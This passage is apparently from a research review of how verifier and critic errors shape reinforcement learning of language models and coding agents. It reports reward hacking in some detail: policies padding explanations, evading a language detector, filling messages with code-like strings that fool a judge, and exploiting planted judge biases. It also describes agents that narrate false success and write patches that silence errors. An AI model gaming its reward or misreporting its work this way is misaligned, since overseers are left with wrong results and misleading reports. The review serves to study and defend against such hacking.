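After the original runs, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's selection error on gates like those used in training. Selection error is the probability that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. It was about 0.21 for the sufficiency verifier and 0.19 for the recall-only one, but only 0.09 for the language-model judge, 0.07 for the stale policy and 0.04 for the coarse taxonomy. The last three often gave the wrong score but usually ranked the explanations correctly. Ranking matters most for group-relative advantages, and these three verifiers did little or no harm.

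Arunkumar and colleagues also report that optimistic verifiers, which overrate explanations on average, did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error as pessimistic ones. That figure depends on their multiplying the selection error by the share of steps on which the model updated, which was low in the exploited runs. Without that factor, their per-run figures give slopes of about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, so the order reverses. If the outcome-only run, which barely trained, is also left out, the slopes are 1.01 and 0.76. The padding is stronger evidence than the ratio that optimistic verifiers are dangerous.

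A second implementation reproduced the padding, but the loss was smaller. Training against the sufficiency verifier lowered the true score by 0.218 points relative to the control in the original runs, and by 0.017 to 0.096 points in ten comparisons with the new code. Seven of the ten losses exceeded two standard errors. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several possible causes of the difference, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for it. They limit their claims to explanations of policy gates, models of up to 4 billion parameters and one training recipe. Several verifiers had only one run in the original experiment.

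### Correct outputs, hacks and rejected outputs

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied a verifier that only accepts or rejects. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They assume that it accepts every correct output, so each output is correct, a hack (wrong but accepted) or rejected. Let p_G be the probability of a correct output and p_H the probability of a hack. Then the acceptance rate p and the hacked share q are

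p = p_G + p_H

q = p_H / p

Before training, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, q(0), is 1 minus the verifier's precision on the model's outputs.

Training raises p, but the reward is the same for correct outputs and hacks. Since p_G = p(1 − q), correctness changes at the rate

dp_G/dt = (1 − q) dp/dt − p dq/dt

The first term is the gain from accepting more outputs, and the second is the loss from a growing hacked share. Correctness falls when the loss is larger. To find out when the hacked share grows, Moya and colleagues track z = log(p_H / p_G), which rises and falls with q:

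dz/dt = p(1 − p)(L + qB)

B, which is never negative, measures how much the parameter changes that favour hacks differ from those that favour correct outputs. L, called leakage, is positive if changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct outputs, and negative if they do the opposite. The term qB creates a feedback loop, since a larger hacked share strengthens the push towards hacks.

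They tested this on a small artificial problem with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each, where they could calculate every probability exactly. Acceptance started at 2/3, L at −1 and B at 4, so the hacked share grows at the start only if q(0) is above 0.25. Putting their settings into the equations gives these starting rates:

| q(0) | Acceptance, dp/dt | Hacked share, dq/dt | Correctness, dp_G/dt |
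|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.054 | −0.012 | +0.056 |
| 0.3 | +0.050 | +0.009 | +0.029 |
| 0.5 | +0.062 | +0.056 | −0.006 |

At q(0) = 0.5, acceptance and correctness diverged immediately, and correctness fell throughout the recorded interval. At 0.1, the hacked share initially shrank, and both acceptance and correctness rose throughout. At 0.3, correctness rose and then fell. As p approaches 1, the gain from acceptance shrinks with (1 − p)², while the shift towards hacks shrinks only with (1 − p), so the shift eventually outweighs the gain if the hacked share is still growing.

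The 0.25 threshold applies only to this problem. When Moya and colleagues changed only the features of the rejected responses, keeping q(0) at 0.3, correctness began to fall almost immediately in one case and never fell in another. A critic's initial precision therefore doesn't determine whether correctness falls during training.

### What audits achieve

Moya and colleagues then trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for that pair, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the verifier with a wrong answer. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, hint-copying and rejected answers, after which 56 percent of its accepted answers were hacks. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, acceptance on test prompts rose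 from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent.

The verifier's scores alone can't guarantee that training removes hacks rather than correct outputs. If the labels were swapped, so that the hacks were correct and the correct outputs were hacks, every score and update would stay the same. An update that removed hacks under the old labels would therefore remove correct outputs under the new ones. A KL penalty has the same limitation, because it limits changes to both kinds of output equally. The probability of either can move by at most √(KL/2), so guaranteeing a change of at most 10 percentage points requires a divergence of no more than 0.02 nats.

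Audits show whether an accepted output is correct. Moya and colleagues propose using them to estimate which parameter change makes hacks more likely, removing the part of that change that would affect the acceptance rate, and moving the parameters in the opposite direction to what remains. Because the acceptance rate stays roughly constant, correct outputs replace the hacks.

The model reached 97.2 percent correctness when every accepted output was audited, and 95.2 percent when a random quarter was audited, about 72 outputs per run. A simpler correction that skipped the removal step ended slightly higher (98.4 and 96.1 percent) but improved more slowly. These audits had no errors, and the hack was a single, easily recognised behaviour. Audits of repository patches would rely on tests, which can be wrong, and a patch critic may have many flaws, some too rare for a small sample to catch.

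### Why false positives grow and false negatives fade

Both experiments concern false positives, bad outputs that the verifier rewards. These usually do more lasting damage than false negatives, correct outputs that the verifier rejects, because each update on a false positive makes the policy more likely to sample and reinforce it again. An update on a false negative makes that output rarer, so the error has fewer chances to recur, and other correct outputs that the verifier accepts can replace it.

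To compare the effects of wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, suppose a policy starts with 40 percent correct outputs, and each round of training doubles the odds of every accepted output relative to every rejected one. One verifier makes no errors. Another wrongly rejects a quarter of the correct outputs, always the same ones. A third wrongly accepts a fixed set of incorrect outputs. Each set of misjudged outputs makes up 10 percent of all outputs at the start. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs under each verifier.

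| Round | No errors | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 57 | 54 | 53 |
| 3 | 84 | 81 | 71 |
| 5 | 96 | 94 | 78 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 79.9 |

False negatives slow training slightly. False positives stop correctness from rising above 80 percent, and the wrong outputs that the verifier accepts double from 10 to 20 percent. Correctness levels off here instead of falling because correct outputs and false positives earn equal rewards. It would fall if the verifier scored false positives higher, or if they were easier to reinforce, as in the digit task.

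In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry when they trained language models on arithmetic with errors planted in the verifier. A verifier that rejected correct answers in a common format only delayed learning. A verifier that rejected every answer in English also only delayed it, although it initially rejected nearly all correct answers. One model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

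Training with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a chosen word did lasting damage to accuracy. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that accuracy reached 85.6 percent with a clean verifier, 64.3 percent when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6 percent when it was "python". Egashira and colleagues explain that "Certainly" could precede a correct calculation, whereas "python" led the model to write code and invent its output. Using an exact verifier on every tenth step largely repaired runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

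### Where the asymmetry fails

False negatives do more harm when the verifier accepts none of the policy's correct outputs. If the verifier in the calculation rejects all correct outputs and accepts the same wrong ones as before, correctness falls from 40 percent to 10 percent after five rounds and 0.4 percent after ten. If it rejects everything, the policy has nothing to learn from, and Egashira and colleagues note that a model can't improve in such a domain. The same risk can arise in a repository when an issue has only one natural fix and the critic rejects it.

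Random errors are different again, because the policy can't learn to trigger or avoid them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for the share w of wrong outputs under GRPO:

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

J = TPR − FPR

TPR is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, FPR is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The direction of learning depends only on J, which is TPR − FPR. A verifier that accepts 80 percent of correct outputs and 30 percent of wrong ones has the same J, 0.5, as one that accepts 70 and 20 percent. A verifier that accepted 20 percent of correct outputs and 30 percent of wrong ones would have a J of −0.1, and training would make the policy worse.

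In Gupta and Joshi's experiments on short Python programs, false positives lowered scores slightly more than false negatives did. At J = 0.3, runs with mostly false negatives scored 16.0 and runs with mostly false positives scored 14.6, compared with 20.8 without errors. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of grade-school mathematics that found random false negatives more damaging, so the evidence is mixed on which kind of random error does more harm.

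False positives also don't always become more common during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on programming problems with weak and with strengthened unit tests. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the weak tests, and the stronger tests rejected 8.82 percent of the rewarded programs, though only about half of those were actually wrong. But the paper concludes that the policy collected these rewards without learning to produce more such programs, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on held-out problems was unaffected. The policy may have little to learn from scattered mistakes that share no pattern. In the arithmetic experiments, rare habits that accompanied wrong answers also tended to disappear, because correct answers earned reward too and displaced them.

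### From built verifiers to a patch critic

The mechanism doesn't depend on how the verifier works. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a policy can find a flaw from repeated reward feedback alone, without access to the verifier's code. A learned critic's errors depend on the text it reads, so at least some are likely to be systematic ones that a policy can learn to trigger, as one did with the reward model in SWE-World.

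Error rates from one verifier don't carry over to others. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a language model that checked its own answers was nearly always right when it rejected one, but a substantial share of the answers it accepted were wrong. Gupta and Joshi found that model-based verifiers mostly err in this direction, but they also cite a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers and rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. A verifier's error rates also change with the policy it checks. One verifier in their survey caught 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model and 17 percent from a stronger one.

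A patch critic also differs from accept-or-reject verifiers in giving continuous scores, so correct patches and convincing wrong ones will rarely tie. Training can remove the convincing wrong patches, despite their high scores, if the critic usually scores correct ones higher. But if it usually scores the wrong ones higher, they can displace correct patches even when they start out rare, as in the earlier example of a critic with an AUC of 0.98. A more useful test than AUC would compare correct patches only with the highest-scoring wrong ones for the same issue.

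## Patches that look correct: what a model reading code approves by mistake

The wrong patches that a critic scores highest are likely to be ones that read well. In an invented example, an accounting program adds up invoice items in dollars. A user reports that it crashes with a KeyError, Python's error for a missing dictionary entry, when an item's currency code is "eur" instead of "EUR". An agent submits this patch:

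```diff
 def total(items, rates):
-    return sum(i.amount * rates[i.currency] for i in items)
+    # Fall back to the base rate if a currency is missing
+    return sum(i.amount * rates.get(i.currency, 1.0) for i in items)
```

The patch changes the line that crashed, uses a common Python idiom and includes a comment explaining the change. It stops the crash, but the program still looks up the currency code without capitalising it, which caused the problem. When the lookup fails, the program now uses an exchange rate of 1, so it counts 100 euros as 100 dollars. A correct fix would capitalise the currency code before looking it up.

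Suppose a euro is worth $1.10 and the program has no rate for yen:

| Item | Original code | Agent's patch | Correct fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 EUR | $110 | $110 | $110 |
| 100 eur | Crash | $100 | $110 |
| 10,000 JPY | Crash | $10,000 | Crash |

The patch also does new harm, because the program used to crash on yen and now produces a wrong total. The patch fails a test that expects $110 for the second item but passes one that only checks for a crash. A reader can also find the mistake, but only by working out what the fallback does to the total in the reported case.

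Real agents seem to write patches like this. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores the repository and writes a checklist for each issue, and a second model grades patches against it. Some patches passed the SWE-bench tests but scored low on the checklist. GPT-5 reviewed such cases from a sample of 100 issues and judged that 54 percent of the failed checklist items raised a useful concern, most often a missed root cause or a missing edge case.

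### Reviewers that can run code

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (November 2026), Shen, Zhang and Wang measured how often AI reviewers accept plausible but wrong patches. They used patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework, and that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They labelled the patches with SWE-ABS, a stronger set of tests for the same issues, then rechecked every label against written rules. This left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

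Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reviewed all 90 patches at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers had the issue, the patched repository and a shell for writing and running their own tests, but not the SWE-ABS tests, the official fix or the agent's messages. The table shows the share of wrong patches they accepted.

| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
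|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

The reviewers accepted fewer wrong patches at higher effort settings, though Opus improved very little beyond medium, and Sonnet's improvement narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance. They rejected only 2 to 7 of the 35 correct patches, depending on the setting. If half of all patches were wrong, about a third of those that Opus accepted at high effort would still be wrong.

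All the reviewers had tools, so the study can't show how much running code helps. They typically ran one or two tests per review, and at low effort Opus ran none in 23 of its 90 reviews. Opus ran more tests and caught more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, but Shen and colleagues don't claim that the extra tests caused the better verdicts. In 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, the reviewer gave a concrete input with its output or a command with its result. Whenever a model skipped its reasoning step, it accepted the patch.

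Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the behaviour that made it wrong. Some of these acceptances may be defensible. After the experiment, Opus labelled whether each issue required the tested behaviour. It judged that the issue clearly required it for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches and didn't require it for 32. The Opus reviewer accepted only one of those six patches at medium or high effort. Nobody checked the labels by hand, and six patches are too few for a reliable rate, but 45 percent may well overstate how often Opus missed a real defect.

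All 55 wrong patches had passed the benchmark's original tests, so a reward based on those tests would have accepted every one. The study therefore identifies patches that can pass both the tests and a reviewer. It doesn't show that reading code is a worse reward than testing it, because even the weakest reviewer did better than the tests on these patches.

Whether a reviewer repeats its mistakes matters for training. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches again at high effort, none of its verdicts changed, although in a sample this small the true rate of change could be as high as 16 percent. Across the study, differences between patches accounted for 56 percent of the variation in whether reviewers caught a wrong patch, while model and effort setting accounted for 5 percent. Averaging several reviews, or replacing one Claude model with another, would probably leave many of these errors in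 place.

Memory may be one source of repeated errors. Shen and colleagues asked Opus to write the official fixes from the issue text alone, and it often reproduced them. At high effort, it accepted 57 percent of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it had fully recalled, and 31 percent where it had recalled only part of the fix. It may have compared patches with the remembered fix and accepted those that resembled it. The issues it remembered might also have been harder to review.

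### Reviewers that only read

Most patch critics have less information than these reviewers. According to Zeng and colleagues, the earlier critics they surveyed score from a fixed prompt, without calling tools or inspecting the repository. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested four general-purpose models under similar conditions, giving each the issue, the full patch and the code around the edits, but no tools. Each of the 360 issues had two patches, one that passed the tests and one that failed them. A reviewer that accepts a failing patch therefore makes a mistake that a test-based reward would avoid.

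In one experiment, Kudum and colleagues combined each reviewer's estimate of failure with that of a second model, and accepted a patch if the combined risk was below one half. They report the share of patches accepted and the average number of wrong decisions per issue on 200 held-out issues. Let a be the share of failing patches accepted and b the share of passing patches rejected. Each issue has one patch of each kind, so

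a + b = wrong decisions per issue

a − b = 2 × share of patches accepted − 1

For GPT-5.5, the best of the four, the right-hand sides are 0.69 and 0.15, so a = 0.42 and b = 0.27. The other three combinations accepted between 53 and 60 percent of the failing patches. Rad and colleagues' J (the acceptance rate for correct outputs minus the rate for wrong ones) was between 0.15 and 0.31. The Claude reviewers had J values between 0.16 and 0.49 on patches selected to be harder. The models, repositories and kinds of wrong patch all differ, so this comparison can't isolate the benefit of tools either.

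Asking for strictness did not fix the problem. When the prompt said that accepting a failing patch carried ten times the penalty of rejecting a good one, all four reviewers incurred higher penalties than they would have by rejecting every patch. GPT-5.5's average penalty was 3.74 per issue, so it still accepted at least 27 percent of the failing patches. This follows from 10a + b = 3.74, where a is the share of failing patches accepted and b is the share of good patches rejected, which can't exceed 1.

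Changing the prompt also shifted the reviewers' estimates of the probability that a patch would fail by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, although the patch and the evidence stayed the same. Much of that shift also appeared when the same prompt was repeated, but for three of the four models, changing the prompt had a clearly larger effect than repeating it. A critic's score can therefore depend on how the developer words the prompt as well as on the code.

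### The agent's own account

A critic given the whole trajectory reads the agent's plans, explanations and claims of success as well as its patch. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter critic on such trajectories and concluded that these critics can give the agent's stated thoughts too much weight relative to the final patch and often rely on stylistic features. In the invoice example, the agent might write "all currency codes now convert correctly" after checking only that the program no longer crashed. This claim may raise the score even though it adds no new information about the code.

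Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, studied this problem in customer-service and shopping tasks. An agent may identify the customer, describe a plan and politely confirm a booking that failed. The researchers asked a 7-billion-parameter model to judge whether each attempt succeeded from the interaction alone, and compared its verdicts with the final state of the simulated database. The model passed 17.3 percent of failed customer-service attempts with generic instructions, and 11.5 percent with instructions the researchers had refined using attempts with known outcomes.

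The difference comes from only three attempts, and overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly, so the rates are weak evidence that better instructions reduce the problem. The rates also count every wrongly passed attempt, whatever misled the judge, so they don't measure how much of the problem comes from the agent's narration.

Raghavendra and colleagues hid the trajectory from all their scorers to make the scorers harder to manipulate. One scorer was GPT-5, prompted to judge correctness from the issue and the patch. When it chose among 16 attempts by a Qwen3 model, the success rate was 37.1 percent, compared with 22.6 percent for a random choice and 51.4 percent for a perfect one. GPT-5 therefore achieved about half of the possible gain over a random choice, and about two fifths on attempts by a stronger coding model.

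In *R2E-Gym*, the agent solved 34.4 percent of issues with one attempt, and at least one of 26 attempts was correct on 64.4 percent. When the trajectory critic chose among the attempts, the success rate levelled off at 42 to 43 percent, so the critic achieved roughly a quarter of the possible gain. GPT-5 is a far stronger model than a 14-billion-parameter critic, so these results don't show that hiding the trajectory helps. A fair comparison would train the same critic on the same attempts with and without the agent's messages.

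Letting the critic see the agent's trajectory as well as the diff probably involves a trade-off. The trajectory can contain real evidence that the diff lacks, such as the output of a test the agent ran. But during reinforcement learning, the policy can change its explanations without changing the patch. If a confident summary adds 0.05 to the score, the policy can get that bonus on every issue, including those it can't solve. Showing the critic only the diff leaves less room to raise the score this way, though the agent also writes the diff's comments and variable names.

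### Training against judges that read outputs

The reviewers above judged outputs from models that had not trained against them. Three other projects, none of which used repository patches, used a judge that reads outputs as the reward in reinforcement learning and saw the policy exploit it.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes assistant tasks in a simulated phone with email, calendar and other apps. The verifier compares each action that changes something with a reference action. Details such as an email's identifier must match exactly, and a language model judges flexible details such as the wording of a message. In the search tasks, the only action that counts is the final message to the user, so the reward depends heavily on the language model's verdict on that message.

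During training, the agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complex strings that looked like code. In the published example, the user had asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events. The agent's message contained convoluted conditional instructions and no answer, but the judge accepted it. Froger and colleagues added a second, task-independent check on the message's style and report that it prevented further exploitation in later experiments. They don't say how common the exploit became or how long the later runs lasted.

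The released verifier had a precision of 0.99 on 450 human-labelled attempts. Those attempts came from models running the benchmark, not from a policy trained to satisfy the verifier. The first version might also have scored well on a similar test, because messages full of meaningless code are rare until training rewards them.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases so that they could follow the exploitation step by step. They describe a judge's score as

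score = true quality + bias + noise

and define reward hacking as training in which average bias rises while average true quality stays flat or falls. Real judges have many biases mixed together, so they used two judges. One scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. The other checked for one chosen feature, which added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward. An answer with a rubric score of 0.4 and the feature therefore beat an answer with a rubric score of 0.8 without it.

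A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with GRPO on instruction following and on medical questions, with four kinds of bonus for each task. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which the gap between the two scores had opened and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps.

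| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instruction following | Particular format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Medical questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |

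The policy found a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature tended to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training towards good answers makes such features more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often. They think the two runs without hacking had none because the rewarded features were too rare for the policy to discover in time.

The rubric score also came from a language model, so it was not an exact measure of quality, but separate benchmarks support the result. The starting model followed 31.7 percent of instructions on IFBench, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Training without a bonus raised this to 33.3 percent, while the three runs with hacking ended between 23.7 and 27.3 percent. On a medical benchmark, training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The run that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1, but the other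 two runs with hacking ended slightly above the starting score, which shows that a policy can improve a little while exploiting a bias.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether hacking can be detected from training logs that contain only the biased reward. An AI agent that compared early and late outputs identified when hacking began to within 16 steps in five of the six runs, and was 82 steps late in the other. A monitor that judged each step separately missed three of the six cases. A habit that looks harmless in one answer is easier to recognise when most answers at a later checkpoint share it.

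The closest case to software development is a web-page experiment in *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026). Tests can't easily capture whether a page looks good or is pleasant to use, so the team first built a static judge that read the source code and screenshots and scored them against a checklist of about 26 items per task. Models trained against static judges wrote longer and longer styling and script code, which raised their scores. The team classes this as reward hacking.

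A judge that ranks models well can still be a poor reward for training, because training compares individual attempts. Before training, the static judge's ranking of eight models closely matched the human ranking, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But it agreed with people on only 34 to 41 percent of 15,698 individual comparisons. Ties may account for some of the disagreement.

The Qwen Team instead used an interactive judge, which scores a recording of the page in use. A model plans a series of clicks, scrolls and form entries, and a program carries them out in a real browser. In reinforcement learning, training with this judge led to higher scores on held-out tasks than training with the static judges, and code length stayed stable. The team attributes this to the judge scoring what the page does instead of how the code looks. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the interactive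 judge also receives the source code. The policy could still inflate that code, but the recording gives the judge evidence that the policy can't improve just by writing more.

The team also used the interactive judge to choose the best of four attempts for further training, which raised an intermediate model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84. The result shows that the judge picks good pages, but it is weak evidence about long training runs, in which the policy has more time to find the judge's errors. The team argues that no fixed verifier stays reliable as the policy improves, and that the two must evolve together.

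### From accepted patches to a changed policy

These studies show that models that read code accept some wrong patches, often repeatedly, and that policies learn to exploit judges that read their outputs. The findings suggest that training against a patch critic would make an agent write more diffs like the one in the invoice example, but this is an inference.

Agents already write such patches, so the policy wouldn't need to invent them. Shen and colleagues report that, across 39 agents, SWE-ABS rejected 18.6 percent of the patches that had passed the original SWE-bench tests. Silencing an error with a fallback value is also a habit that an agent can apply to many issues, unlike a mistake specific to one function. The results on planted biases suggest that the policy would first pick up features that usually accompany correct work, which may include small changes near the crash and clear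 comments.

When the agent can solve an issue, correct patches would compete for reward with patches that hide the error. When every attempt fails, the update still reinforces whichever wrong patch the critic scores highest. If that patch hides the error, the agent learns to hide errors on issues it can't solve, and it may start doing the same on issues it can.

The drift could also take another form, as in SWE-World, where the reward came from a predicted test report and training collapsed into short patches. To measure the drift towards convincing wrong patches directly, researchers would train a coding agent against a fixed patch critic, run stronger tests on the accepted patches at each checkpoint, and count how many of those that fail hide the reported error. They would also need a comparison run rewarded by ordinary tests, because ordinary tests let some of these patches through too.

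## SWE-RM, where two critics select equally well but train differently

Shum and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, ran part of that experiment (released December 2025, presented at ICLR 2026). They trained coding agents on repository issues against fixed critics and tracked the agents' success rate on SWE-bench Verified. Two of the critics were almost equally good at best-of-n selection, yet an agent trained with one improved smoothly, while training with the other collapsed. Shum and colleagues attribute the difference to the critics' AUC and calibration. The collapse is important evidence about patch critics, but this explanation only partly holds up.

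### The finished critic

SWE-RM is a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts critic with 30 billion parameters. It uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so scoring takes relatively little compute. To train it, the team collected more than 400,000 trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4 and two Qwen3-Coder models, Flash and Max. About 100,000 were usable, and they cover roughly 170 repositories, compared with 10 or 11 for earlier critics. The team used fail-to-pass tests to label the trajectories and dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, because such tasks typically have unfair tests or vague descriptions.

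The critic can read 256,000 tokens at once, while most earlier critics could read 32,000. A critic can't select a correct attempt that is too long for it to score. In one comparison, only 12.5 percent of the trajectories fit in a 32,000-token window, and choosing the best of 32 attempts solved 67.4 percent of issues. With 256,000 tokens, the critic could score every trajectory, and the same procedure solved 74.4 percent.

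With 32 attempts to choose from, SWE-RM raised Flash's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6 to 62.0 percent and Max's from 67.0 to 74.6 percent. Its AUC was 0.783 on Flash's attempts and 0.768 on Max's, and its calibration error was about 0.05 on both.

### Verifiers A and B

The two critics that behaved so differently in training were smaller, earlier models. Shum and colleagues call them verifier A and verifier B.

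| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from best-of-n selection | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| Calibration error | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Training trajectories | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Correct to incorrect | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Agents that wrote them | Qwen3-Coder and Claude | Claude only |
| Source of the tasks | Several datasets | SWE-rebench only |
| Reinforcement learning | Smooth improvement | Instability, then collapse |

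The team also plotted the scores of 32 attempts at each of eight issues. Verifier A consistently scored the correct attempts high and the incorrect ones low. Verifier B often scored correct attempts low and incorrect ones high, so its scores for the two groups overlapped.

The invented group below shows how selection can miss this. Critics X and Y score the same four attempts at one issue.

| Attempt | Correct? | X's score | Advantage from X | Y's score | Advantage from Y |
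|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | +1.15 | 0.9 | +1.09 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | +0.82 | 0.4 | −0.47 |
| 3 | no | 0.3 | −0.82 | 0.8 | +0.78 |
| 4 | no | 0.2 | −1.15 | 0.1 | −1.41 |

Both critics choose attempt 1, so they perform equally well at selection. Training uses all four scores, and with critic Y it reinforces a wrong attempt and discourages a correct one. Shum and colleagues are therefore right that developers shouldn't pick a reward critic on selection results alone.

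The example doesn't explain a collapse, though. Critic Y's advantages for the two correct attempts still add up to +0.62, so the policy should keep learning, but more slowly.

### Does calibration give the right gradient?

Shum and colleagues argue in an appendix that poor calibration biases training. Let c be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one, let r be the critic's score, and let g be the change in the policy's parameters that makes the attempt more likely (the gradient of its log-probability). Training on true correctness would follow the average of c × g over many attempts, while training on the critic follows the average of r × g. If the critic is calibrated, 70 percent of the attempts it scores at 0.7 are correct, and likewise for every other score. They conclude that the two averages are then equal, so a calibrated critic gives an unbiased gradient.

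That doesn't follow. Calibration fixes how many of the attempts with a given score are correct, but the gradient also depends on which ones. For a calibrated critic, the difference between the averages is

E[c × g] − E[r × g] = E[Cov(c, g | r)]

where E is the average over attempts and Cov(c, g | r) is the covariance between correctness and g among attempts with the same score. It is zero if correct and incorrect attempts with the same score have the same average g. They usually won't, since they contain different code.

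The simplest counterexample is a critic that ignores its input. If the agent solves 40 percent of issues and the critic gives every attempt 0.4, the calibration error is exactly 0. The average gradient is then 0.4 × E[g], and

E[g] = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The agent learns nothing. Group-relative advantages lead to the same result, since every score equals the group mean.

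This critic has an AUC of only 0.5, so a developer who checked both metrics would reject it. But a critic can pass both checks and still ignore the patch. Suppose the agent solves half of the issues 90 percent of the time and the other half 20 percent of the time, and the critic outputs 0.9 for every attempt at the first kind and 0.2 for every attempt at the second. Its calibration error is still 0, and its AUC over all attempts is 0.85, well above SWE-RM's. But every attempt in a training group gets the same score, so the agent again learns nothing.

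If a critic gave every attempt at an issue the same score, best-of-n selection would reveal the problem, because choosing among tied attempts is no better than choosing at random. Selection depends only on the highest-scored attempt in each group, but it still tests whether the critic can tell attempts at the same issue apart. The paper's pooled AUC and calibration error don't test that separately.

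Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model, however accurate, trains a policy very slowly if its scores vary little across the policy's outputs, because the training objective is then nearly flat. They also showed that the same reward model can produce enough variation for one language model and too little for another. Dividing the scores by their group's standard deviation counteracts low variation, except when all the scores in the group are identical.

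A critic can also be badly calibrated without harming training. Take a perfectly calibrated critic for an agent that solves half of its issues, and multiply every score by 0.1. The average score falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.45, more than twice verifier B's. The group-relative advantages don't change, because the multiplication shrinks each score's distance from the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change them either. Shum and colleagues used group-relative advantages in their training runs. In the simpler update they analyse in their appendix, adding a constant has no average effect because E[g] is zero, and multiplying the scores changes only the size of the step.

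Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, come closer to stating what a critic needs. They study rewards for unfinished coding attempts and rewrite the update from one group as a sum over pairs of attempts. Leaving out the clipping rule, it is proportional to

Σ (r_i − r_j)(g_i − g_j)

Each pair pushes the policy towards the attempt with the higher score, and the push grows with the gap between the scores. AUC counts each reversed pair as one error, although a pair that the critic reverses by 0.6 affects training a lot and one that it reverses by 0.01 hardly does.

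SWE-RM's analysis also shows that averaging over B groups shrinks random errors in the update by a factor of √B but leaves recurring errors at full size. Neither AUC nor calibration error distinguishes between the two types of error.

Poor calibration can still be a useful warning sign, because a critic trained on little data may be poor at everything, including calibration. Distortions that change the gaps between scores within a group also alter the update. But the theory gives no reason to expect that correcting verifier B's calibration would have prevented the run from failing.

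### What else separated A from B

The two verifiers also differed in label ratio, source agents and source datasets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of calibration. Shum and colleagues varied these factors separately in other experiments, which give some idea of each factor's effect. The table shows the effect of the label ratio on critics that scored attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max.

| Correct to incorrect in training data | AUC | Calibration error | Success with best of 32 |
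|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

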